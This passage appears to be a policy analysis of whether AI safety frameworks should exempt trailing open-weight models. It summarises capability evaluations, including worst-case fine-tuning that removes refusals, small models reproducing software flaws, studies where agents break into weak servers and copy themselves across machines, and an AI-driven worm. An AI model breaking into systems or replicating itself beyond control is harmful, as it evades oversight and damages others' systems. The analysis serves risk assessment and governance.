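| Finding errors in 52 unpublished protocols | 36.4% (80th-percentile expert) | Below |

The model was good at answering questions from text but weaker at working out why an experiment had failed. Extra training data aimed at that weakness didn't bring it up to the experts' level. OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had rated below High, did better on most of these tests. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran its own evaluations and also rated the worst-case version below o3 in overall reliability and depth.

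The hacking version gained little from its training. On professional-level puzzles it scored three percentage points below o3, and without hints neither model completed any of five simulated attacks on a network. Wallace and colleagues attributed most of the failures to general weaknesses as an agent, such as poor time management, clumsy use of tools and giving up too early. Developers have since worked hard to reduce these weaknesses. The researchers also estimated that the model would solve three-quarters of the professional puzzles if it had 367 attempts at each. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching published code for flaws, but probably not when trying to break into a live system undetected.

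METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang reviewed the method and made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 the reviewers marked most urgent. Its internal safety board then concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in biology or hacking, even after the extra training.

OpenAI also asked whether the release would add much to what existing open models could already do. It found that on most of the biology tests another open model, such as DeepSeek R1 or Kimi K2, scored at or near gpt-oss's level. OpenAI hadn't given those rivals any worst-case training, so the comparison probably exaggerated gpt-oss's lead. But Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of open releases could reach High through individually minor steps. They thought that even small open models might get there if progress continued.

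The study probably understates what an attacker could achieve. The researchers had little training data, none of it involving undisclosed flaws in real software, and they gave the model fairly simple tools. They also ran the biology and hacking tests only on the larger model. OpenAI's conclusion about gpt-oss-20b presumably relies on that model being weaker, much as Google relies on Gemini to justify testing Gemma less. OpenAI's inference is better supported, because it tested the larger model as an attacker would have it, with its refusals removed and running outside the company's servers.

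Gemma 4 31B, for which Google has published no such test, is at least as strong on some general measures. On GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, gpt-oss-120b scored 80.1% and 14.9%, between four and five points below Gemma on each. (OpenAI's model has the higher rating in competitive programming.)

### Biology: knowledge without proof of uplift

Knowledge tests take few resources to run, and open models do well on them. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives results for four models on WMDP, a question set that NVIDIA names as a proxy for hazardous knowledge.

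| Model | WMDP biology (1,273 questions) | WMDP chemistry (408 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.4% | 76.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 86.3% | 73.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 83.2% | 65.9% |
| Code World Model | 78.1% | 64.6% |

The models refused hardly any of the questions, because the questions cover concepts with harmless uses as well as harmful ones. Their biology scores are close for such different models. A developer could use the test to show that a new model knows no more than existing ones, as the report does, but the test can't show whether any of the four models would help someone in a laboratory.

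*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, warns that accuracy on written tasks may not predict performance in the laboratory. Leading models have moved well past gpt-oss on written tests. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that models outperformed experts with doctorates on open-ended questions in chemistry and biology, and also on writing protocols and troubleshooting laboratory work, where gpt-oss-120b had trailed experts in summer 2025. If small open models lag the leaders by six to twelve months, some may have reached the same level in the second half of 2026, though the lag may be different in biology.

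*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) comes closest to measuring uplift. It describes the largest public randomised trial of whether language models help novices with dual-use biology, meaning laboratory skills useful for both medicine and weapons. Earlier studies of hands-on work had ten participants or fewer, or covered only short tasks. The researchers preregistered their design, fixed the statistical analysis before they learned which group was which, and had independent judges assess the outcomes.

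Novices who used language models did not do significantly better on the trial's primary outcome than those who did not. The trial can't rule out a modest effect, and it covered only models from mid-2025. Still, models of that period already did well on biology benchmarks, so the result weakens the case that a high written score means a model would give real help.

The trial's age makes it less informative about the best closed models of late 2026. It is more relevant to small open models, because Gemma 4 31B scores about as well on GPQA as the leading closed models of mid-2025 did. A novice would probably get no more help from Gemma than the trial's participants got from their models, especially as Gemma is weak at recalling facts. But someone planning an attack could train an open model further on laboratory work.

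### Hacking on a single graphics card

There is direct evidence about the hacking abilities of models that fit on one graphics card. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of twelve versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, with 4 to 35 billion parameters, on a card with 96 gigabytes of memory. Each model received a program's source code and a description of a known flaw, and had to construct an input that crashed the flawed version of the program but not the repaired one. Defenders do this to confirm bug reports, and attackers can do it as a step towards a working exploit.

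The researchers ran twelve model versions three times each on ten tasks from CyberGym, a public benchmark built from real flaws in open-source software. The models had two hours per run and no internet access. Even the version with 4 billion parameters solved most of the six easier tasks. Across all twelve versions, 85% of runs on the easier tasks succeeded, compared with 19% on the four harder ones. Two of the easier tasks are weak evidence, because almost any input solves them.

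Newer models did much better on the harder tasks. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 succeeded in one of its twelve runs, Qwen3.6 in four, and a lower-precision version of Qwen3.8 in eight. The full-precision Qwen3.8 succeeded in four, but it was slower and ran out of time in seven of its twelve runs. Lower precision did little harm overall. A lower-precision copy of Qwen3.5 27B, with 14 gigabytes of weights, succeeded in 19 of its 30 runs, and the full-size copy succeeded in 18.

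In nearly every run García-Carrasco and colleagues examined, including the failures, the model had found the right part of the program and understood the flaw. Runs failed because the model couldn't turn that understanding into a working file. In one task on image-processing software, 13 of 36 runs never produced a file with the correct opening bytes, and all 13 failed. One model submitted 243 files with the same wrong first byte. The newer models made more tool calls and wrote more before they stopped, and the researchers suspect that the models used the extra effort to check and repair their work.

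The study has no human baseline and didn't run a closed model in the same setup, so it doesn't show how far the small models trail humans or closed models. The flaws were already public, and some may have been in the models' training data. Crashing a program is also much easier than taking control of it.

AISI has compared much larger open models with closed ones. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports its mid-2026 tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two of the leading open models at the time. On 70 short tasks, from novice to expert level, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. Overall, AISI estimated a lag of four to seven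 months, down from six to ten months for the open models it had tested in 2025.

The simulated networks had no active defenders and didn't penalise a model for setting off alarms, so they were easier to attack than a well-protected company's would be. On the other hand, AISI made no special effort to bring out the open models' best performance, and the models' safeguards hardly interfered. The open models also cost less to run, which matters when an attacker can succeed by trying many times. A full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with the older closed models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and little more than a dollar with DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI cautions against extending its findings beyond hacking.

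### Models that copy themselves

A program that spreads from one machine to the next is hard to stop, because defenders have to find and disable every copy. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) at Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, tested whether language models could spread this way. They told an AI agent to break into a server, copy a model and its software onto it, and start the copy running. Each server had one easily exploited flaw and no other defences.

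| Model | Hardware | Working copies, excluding refusals | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 35B | 1 card | 0 of 25 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 1 card | 4 of 31 (13%) | 13% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 1 card | 16 of 48 (33%) | 27% |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 2 cards | 9 of 47 (19%) | 7% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Closed | 0 of 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Closed | 12 of 36 (33%) | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Closed | 29 of 36 (81%) | 73% |

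Air and colleagues leave refusals out of their success rates. That is the right measure for an open model, but for a closed one the last column is closer to what an attacker would experience. In that column, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model did better than GPT-5.4. The comparison is loose, though, because the closed models copied a Qwen model's weights, as they couldn't copy their own, and they worked through different software.

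In a longer test, the researchers gave Qwen3.6 27B a single instruction on one machine. The model copied itself to a second machine, the copy there spread to a third, and the copy on the third spread to a fourth. The machines were on three continents, and the sequence took 2 hours and 41 minutes with no human help. This required three successes in a row, which is uncommon at the rates in the table.

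The models did all this because they were told to, so the study shows what they can do, not what they would try unprompted. It is stronger evidence of danger than any question-and-answer test, but it covers only attacks on badly protected servers. Earlier work did not test the break-in. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) covered thirty models, chosen mainly from open families because a copied closed model would still depend on its developer's servers.

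Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, built a worm that runs open-weight models on the machines it infects, so the attacker pays nothing for each new infection and no AI company can cut the worm off. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises what appears to be the same experiment. In fifteen week-long trials on an isolated network of 33 machines, the worm copied itself to about 20 of them on average. It also used public advisories to exploit three flaws disclosed after its model's training data ended. The researchers deliberately made the network vulnerable and didn't try to hide the worm. A worm like this can use only the computers it captures, so an attacker would have good reason to choose the smallest model that can do the job.

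### Filtering hazardous material out of the training data

Because attackers can strip out refusals, some researchers have tried to keep models from learning dangerous knowledge in the first place. A developer can remove documents on topics such as dangerous pathogens before training begins, and the released model will then lack that knowledge unless someone teaches it.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) compared a baseline trained on unfiltered text with versions trained on filtered text, all with 6.9 billion parameters. The strictest filter, a blocklist, removed 8.42% of documents from the main stage of training and 9.36% from the shorter final stage. The researchers concluded that filtering makes a model more resistant to tampering. They got their best results, which they call state of the art, by combining the strict filter with two further safeguards added after pre-training.

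It is unclear whether the result holds for stronger models. The researchers trained each model on 550 billion tokens, which by the usual rule of thumb takes about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a thirtieth of the estimate for Phi-4. A larger model trained on trillions of tokens may infer the missing knowledge from related material. A blocklist that removes roughly one document in twelve must also remove a lot of harmless text, and a developer of medical models would notice the loss.

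OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the text from several other biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues tested the effect of this reduction by comparing gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut. The two did about equally well on the biology tests, so the reduction seems to have had little effect. The researchers didn't isolate the effect of the filter. Despite both measures, gpt-oss-120b scored about the same as Llama 4 Maverick on the WMDP biology test, but WMDP covers neighbouring dual-use concepts, and the filter may have removed more specific material.

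Filtering also can't stop a user from supplying what the model lacks. Wallace and colleagues found that most of the biology gains in their worst-case version came from ending its refusals and letting it browse the web. A filtered model with a search tool could presumably look up some of the removed material if it is public.

Filtering is harder to apply to hacking. The models in these tests mostly needed general skill at programming and at carrying out long tasks, and a developer can't filter that out without making the product much worse.

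### Where this leaves the five families

None of the models these researchers name in their biology and hacking results belongs to the five families, though other evaluators may have tested models from some of those families. Hintze (2026) included Gemma and Nemotron in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, but that was a study of artificial life. He asked models to write a short program that trains a tiny new language model, which must then reproduce the program so that the cycle can continue.

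Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.6 27B succeeded, while the other five open models with 14 to 32 billion parameters failed. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra failed in five rounds despite having 550 billion parameters, and smaller Gemma models that Hintze ran locally also failed. The tiny models can only repeat the program, so the result is evidence of coding skill but does not show whether Gemma could copy itself to another computer.

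The Qwen results are probably the best available evidence about Gemma. Qwen3.5 27B, which is close to Gemma 4 31B in general ability, succeeded in 18 of its 30 runs in García-Carrasco and colleagues' study, so it would be surprising if Gemma never succeeded. The Qwen results are weaker evidence about Phi, Granite and Command, whose general scores are lower or hard to compare.

García-Carrasco and colleagues tested all twelve Qwen versions in about 100 hours of computing and published their setup, so testing one Gemma or Granite model directly would take perhaps a day on a single GPU.

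## Is it sound to exempt models that trail the frontier?

The exemption was sound while the strongest models fell short of every danger threshold. A company that tested its best model and found nothing alarming could reasonably assume the same of models that were weaker in every relevant skill. This reasoning fails once a leading model reaches a threshold, because trailing models will probably reach it some months later. By then the leaders will have moved further ahead, so most of the rules will still exempt the trailing models.

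### One model under six rules

The table shows what each company's rule would require if the company had built Gemma 4 31B, Google's 31-billion-parameter reasoning model, and was about to publish its weights in April 2026.

| Rule | A model is in scope if | Gemma 4 31B | Threshold review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | It matches or exceeds the most advanced models | Falls short | Need not |
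| Google's 2026 rule | Its general abilities come near or exceed those of other Google models | Probably falls short of Gemini | Need not, but may run a lighter check |
| Microsoft's 2025 rule | Staff expect that it may pass the frontier, or pre-training took more than 10^26 FLOP | Neither | Need not |
| Microsoft's 2026 rule | A frontier AI law covers it, or Microsoft made it by very heavy fine-tuning | Probably neither | Need not |
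| NVIDIA's definition | It exceeds the most advanced models | Falls short | Need not |
| NVIDIA's scoring table | It scores MR4 or MR5 for use, capabilities or autonomy | MR4 or MR5 | Must do a detailed risk assessment, though perhaps not of weapons or hacking |

Gemma scored 39 on Artificial Analysis's index that April, against 57 for the best closed models. Google pointed out that human raters had placed it third among open models, but Kili Technology puts it 43rd on the same leaderboard when closed models are included. Google's marketing might still suggest a different answer in the first row, because its launch post promised "frontier-level capabilities with significantly less hardware overhead", and a model that truly matched the frontier would be in scope at Seoul.

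The model is also well below Microsoft's old compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP. By the usual rule of thumb, a model of this size would need about 540 trillion training tokens to pass it, fifteen times the largest count in the European Commission's worked examples. The model probably also falls below the EU's threshold, which now matters for Microsoft.

Only NVIDIA's scoring table puts Gemma 4 in scope. Google advertises the model for code, images and agent work, so under the criteria of Simkin and colleagues it has at least a "wide-variety of distinct capabilities", which scores MR4. IBM and Cohere have no scope test and would give it their ordinary review for everyday harms.

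So the same model gets five exemptions and one detailed assessment, and no rule clearly requires anyone to check whether it could help with a weapon or a cyberattack.

### The case for leaving weaker models out

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association whose members include Google and Microsoft, makes the most general argument for exempting trailing models. Its *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) presents safety frameworks as an addition to ordinary risk management, reserved for the most severe risks from "the most advanced AI models". The frameworks are meant partly to prepare for capabilities that have not emerged yet, which will nearly always appear first in a leading model. An evaluator with a month for testing will learn more from the newest flagship than from a model that matches last year's flagships.

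Testers can also draw conclusions about a weak model from a strong one. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) calls this a relative capability assessment and gives the example of checking whether a new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than one that staff have already evaluated. Google reasoned similarly about Gemma 3, but the Forum's version is more careful because testers compare the models within the domain of concern instead of on general ability.

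Exempting trailing models also saves money and expert time. The Frontier Model Forum notes that evaluations vary widely in the resources they take and the strength of the evidence they produce, so developers choose among them based on budget and the model's expected capability. Google's manipulation study for Gemini 3 Pro needed hundreds of participants for a single domain. Doing the same for all five sizes of Gemma 4 would take many more people and much more expert time, and few people are qualified to run the biology tests. Microsoft says it wants to catch highly capable models early "without imposing requirements on less capable models".

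Companies also argue that a weaker model adds little danger when stronger ones are already available. Microsoft (2024) made this case in comments on open weights to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US agency. It wrote that if a model poses no more risk than information already on the internet, its developer may decide that distributing it widely does not meaningfully change the marginal risk, meaning the risk beyond what already exists. Someone planning to misuse an open model in 2026 would have little reason to choose Gemma over the larger GLM or Kimi models.

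One developer's restraint may also achieve little if others don't join in. Google writes that some safeguards lose much of their social value unless the whole industry applies them. Alibaba, which makes some of the strongest small open models, was not among the twenty companies that had signed the Seoul commitments by March 2025. If Google held back a Gemma model, an attacker could download one of Alibaba's Qwen models instead.

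Finally, open models do a lot of good. In the same comments, Microsoft lists lower costs for people who reuse them, research that others can reproduce, training for students, and safety tools such as content filters. A university laboratory that had to pay for a weapons evaluation before each release would probably release fewer models.

Most of this supports testing weaker models less, but very little of it supports exempting them from testing. Cost is a reason to choose the cheaper assessments in the Forum's range, but even a relative assessment is a test that staff have to run and record. A stronger model's results can show that a weaker model is below the threshold only if the stronger model was below it too.

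### Fixed thresholds and a moving frontier

Danger thresholds stay fixed, but a scope test that compares models with the current leaders changes every few weeks.

Gemma 4 31B scored 39 on the index, while the best closed model at the end of April 2025 scored 35. Had Google published the same model in April 2025, it would have topped the index and very probably counted as a frontier model under both the Seoul definition and Google's. In April 2026 it met neither definition, but an attacker could do at least as much with it as he could have a year earlier, except where defences had improved.

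The pattern is easy to write down. Let F(t) be the capability of the best model at time t, and L the lag of trailing models, so that a trailing model's capability is F(t − L). If the leaders reach a threshold at time t*, the trailing models reach it at t* + L. But a comparative scope test looks at the gap between the two:

gap = F(t) − F(t − L) ≈ r × L

The leading models rose from 35 to 57 on Artificial Analysis's index in about eleven months, or two points a month. At that rate, a model nine months behind would trail by 18 points, which is how far Gemma 4 31B stood behind the best closed models. As long as the lag and the rate hold steady, the gap never closes, and trailing models can pass one danger threshold after another without losing their exemption.

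Faster progress makes this worse. If the leaders gained four points a month and the lag stayed at nine months, the gap would double to 36 points. The trailing model would look even less like a frontier model, even though it would reach any given threshold sooner.

In the text AGORA archived, the Seoul signatories promise to monitor how close a frontier model is to breaching a threshold, but they don't promise to do the same for models that trail the frontier and are approaching the same thresholds.

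### Putting dates on it

OpenAI first treated a launch as High in cyber security when it released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026, according to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). Adding the measured lags to that date gives a rough forecast of when open models would reach the same level.

| Type of open model | Measured lag | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| Best open models, general ability | 4 to 6 months | June to August 2026 |
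| Best open models, hacking | 4 to 7 months | June to September 2026 |
| Models that fit on one gaming card, general ability | 6 to 12 months | August 2026 to February 2027 |
| A model with the same lag as Gemma 4 31B, general ability | 8 to 12 months | October 2026 to February 2027 |

If this is right, some open model has probably reached that level already, and a small one either has or soon will. The small one would still be well short of the frontier under the Seoul, Google and NVIDIA definitions.

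The starting date is uncertain, though. OpenAI used the High label as a precaution, so GPT-5.3-Codex may have been somewhat below the threshold, which would make every date later. Google and Microsoft also define their cyber levels differently from OpenAI and might place the crossing earlier or later.

The bigger assumption is that lags measured on general indices carry over to dangerous skills. This seems about right for the best open models in hacking, where AISI measured the lag directly and got nearly the same figure as Epoch AI did for general ability. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reports that the top score on *WMDP-Cyber*, a quiz on hacking knowledge, rose from 68.9 to 88.0 in one year, so a model six months behind might trail by about ten points.

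The same analysis found that open models scored notably lower than closed ones only on biological risks. It also found that four models, including OpenAI's closed o4-mini, beat human experts at troubleshooting laboratory protocols. The open gpt-oss-120b fell short of experts at this skill in OpenAI's own tests. The lag in biology is therefore probably longer than the table suggests, though nobody seems to have estimated its length in months.

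Small models trail most on long tasks with many steps, such as a serious attack on a network, so the dates in the last two rows are probably too early. But Qwen models that fit on a single GPU already break into weakly protected servers about as often as some closed models released a month or two earlier. The table is good enough to show that the problem is a matter of months or a year or two, but not that a particular Gemma model has crossed a particular line.

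### Does society adapt in the meantime?

A supporter of the exemption can accept all of this and reply that the lag is useful because defenders get the strongest models first. They can use them to find and fix flaws before anyone can download an equally capable model, so a capability level that was dangerous in February may be much less dangerous by the following winter.

Google already reasons this way about stolen weights. It recommends no more than Security Level 2+ for a model at the critical cyber level, because automated defence and social adaptation make the costs of higher security "likely not warranted". It makes a similar point about manipulation, where harm builds more slowly and society can develop defences. It reasons the other way about CBRN weapons, because some of them are hard to defend against and a leak could do great damage.

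This division seems right, and it roughly fits the lags. Open models follow the frontier most closely in hacking, where defenders can also move fastest. They trail further in biology, but a lag of a year or even two is short compared with the time it takes to develop and stockpile a vaccine. The argument that defenders will have time to adapt is therefore reasonable for hacking, at least for organisations that install updates promptly, but weak for biological weapons.

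It also supports a narrower policy than an exemption. If a release is safe because defenders have used the lag to prepare, someone should check that they have. A company could, for example, hold back an open model until software makers had fixed the flaws that a leading model found. To do that, the company would need to know what its open model can do.

### Are closed models a fair comparison?

The marginal-risk argument depends on what the new model is compared with. Microsoft acknowledged in 2024 that the developer of a closed model keeps controls it would give up by publishing the weights.

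The first open model to reach a capability level adds something new, even if closed models reached it a year before. It should be compared with other open models and with what an attacker can get out of closed ones despite their safeguards. Google's reviewers may compare safeguards in this way, but only for a model that Google has decided to assess.

Comparing a new model only with other open models creates a different problem. Once one developer publishes a model at a given level, everyone else can publish at that level and truthfully say that the added risk is small. Google may also lower the security it recommends for its own weights if other public models with similar capabilities have weaker protection. Each decision is reasonable, but together they let the least careful developer set the standard for all of them. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI warned of the same effect from a series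 of small steps. The argument that the added risk is small still seems to hold for an individual release, since withholding the twentieth equally capable model protects nobody. It is much weaker for the first model of its size to reach a given capability, because a worm, for instance, can spread to many more machines if its model runs on one graphics card.

### What happens after the download

The risk from an open-weight model can fall or rise after release, even though the published weights don't change. Defences improve, and an old model's knowledge of software flaws loses value as people patch them, although a model can also look up newer flaws, as Guan and colleagues' worm did. Attackers' tools improve too. Someone can make last year's model do things it couldn't do at release by connecting it to better software, letting it think for longer or training it on new data.

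Companies handle capability gains after an assessment by testing closed models again. Google's alert thresholds leave a margin for gains before the next assessment, and the company updates its safety cases as it learns from incidents. A later assessment of an open model can't undo its release, so the safety margin would have to cover improvements over the whole period in which people might use the weights. It would need to be wider than the margin Google allows for Gemini, but Google has published no margin for Gemma.

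### Where else to draw the line

Developers could screen every open release. Microsoft came close to proposing this in 2024, when it called risk assessment "a crucial step in planning the release of any AI model". It suggested that a developer could run WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, look for signs of harmful capabilities, and consider using CUT to remove such knowledge from the model. Microsoft published Phi-4 that December without CBRN results. Google's optional check for models below the frontier would also achieve this if Google made it compulsory.

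Screening a model costs little, as García-Carrasco and colleagues' hacking tests showed. Outsiders can do it too. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice (F1.5)* covers thirteen models across five kinds of risk, with Gemma 3 27B alongside closed models such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. But a quick screen won't reveal what a determined attacker could bring out with a month of fine-tuning. A developer that treated a pass as proof of safety might be worse off than one that knew it hadn't tested the model.

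A fixed capability threshold would require a full review of any model above it, however far the model trailed the frontier. Microsoft suggested this for the gravest risks, such as help with CBRN weapons. A regulator would define the capabilities, and any model that had them would trigger obligations such as licensing, however widely its developer distributed it. Much of the work is already done, since METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks it compared in March 2025. Companies would only have to stop limiting those thresholds to frontier models.

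A floor also needs a screening test to identify the models above it. The Forum's relative assessments would provide a low-effort screen if the company kept the reference model fixed. Google, for example, could use Gemini 3 Pro, which it found to be below its critical levels in November 2025. Staff would clear any open model that scored consistently lower than Gemini 3 Pro in each dangerous domain, and fully review any that didn't. Gemma 4 31B would probably have passed in April 2026, because it trailed the leaders by at least eight months and Gemini 3 Pro was five months old. A successor with the same lag would match Gemini 3 Pro at some point between July and November 2026, and would then need a review that Google's present rule doesn't require.

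Any floor that companies set today may be hard to keep, because phones could run models above it within a few years. Regulators would then have to raise the floor or stop most open releases. Raising it could be right if defences had caught up. The advantage over the present rules is that someone would have to argue for raising it, whereas the line now drifts upward by default.

One option is to have the release of weights itself trigger a review, because it can't be undone. In October 2023 the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that Microsoft sponsors, published guidance that scales a developer's precautions to both a model's capability and its availability. Microsoft endorsed the guidance and recommended phased releases, so that a developer could respond to surprises on a small scale before publishing weights that it can't take back.

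Requiring developers to host a model on their own servers before publishing its weights fits the problem better than any rule based on the model's rank. But applied to every model, the requirement would be far too broad, because people publish large numbers of harmless models, many of them minor variants of someone else's. The burden would fall hardest on universities and small companies, which publish weights most readily and have the fewest evaluators. The rule would therefore need to apply only to models above a capability threshold. Even then, developers would learn little during the hosted stage about what people would do after fine-tuning the model on their own machines.

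One option is to count the teacher model's compute when deciding whether a distilled model is exempt. New York's legislature took a similar approach in the original RAISE Act, which covered some models distilled from frontier models, but later dropped the clause. Among the five companies, Microsoft comes closest with its one-third rule for fine-tuning, which doesn't cover distillation.

Adding a teacher model's training compute to its student's would cover too many models. If a teacher took 10^26 FLOP and a 12-billion-parameter student took 7 × 10^23, the total would be about 1.007 × 10^26, just over California's threshold. A student small enough for a phone would also be over it, because almost all of the total comes from the teacher. New York avoided this by requiring that the student have similar capabilities to the teacher, but then a regulator has to measure capabilities anyway. Developers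 would also have to disclose which models wrote their training data, which they may not know for text from the open web.

One option is to regulate the company. Under the *FRONTIER Act*, a bill in the US House of Representatives, licensed outside reviewers would assess whether a "very large frontier developer" has an adequate framework, governance and risk monitoring. Because the review covers the company, it could include Google's handling of Gemma even though Gemma isn't a frontier model. But it would cost more than a benchmark run, and the reviewer would still judge Google by a framework that lets it skip Gemma, unless the reviewer treated that gap as a flaw. A small firm that published a very capable model would not be reviewed at all.
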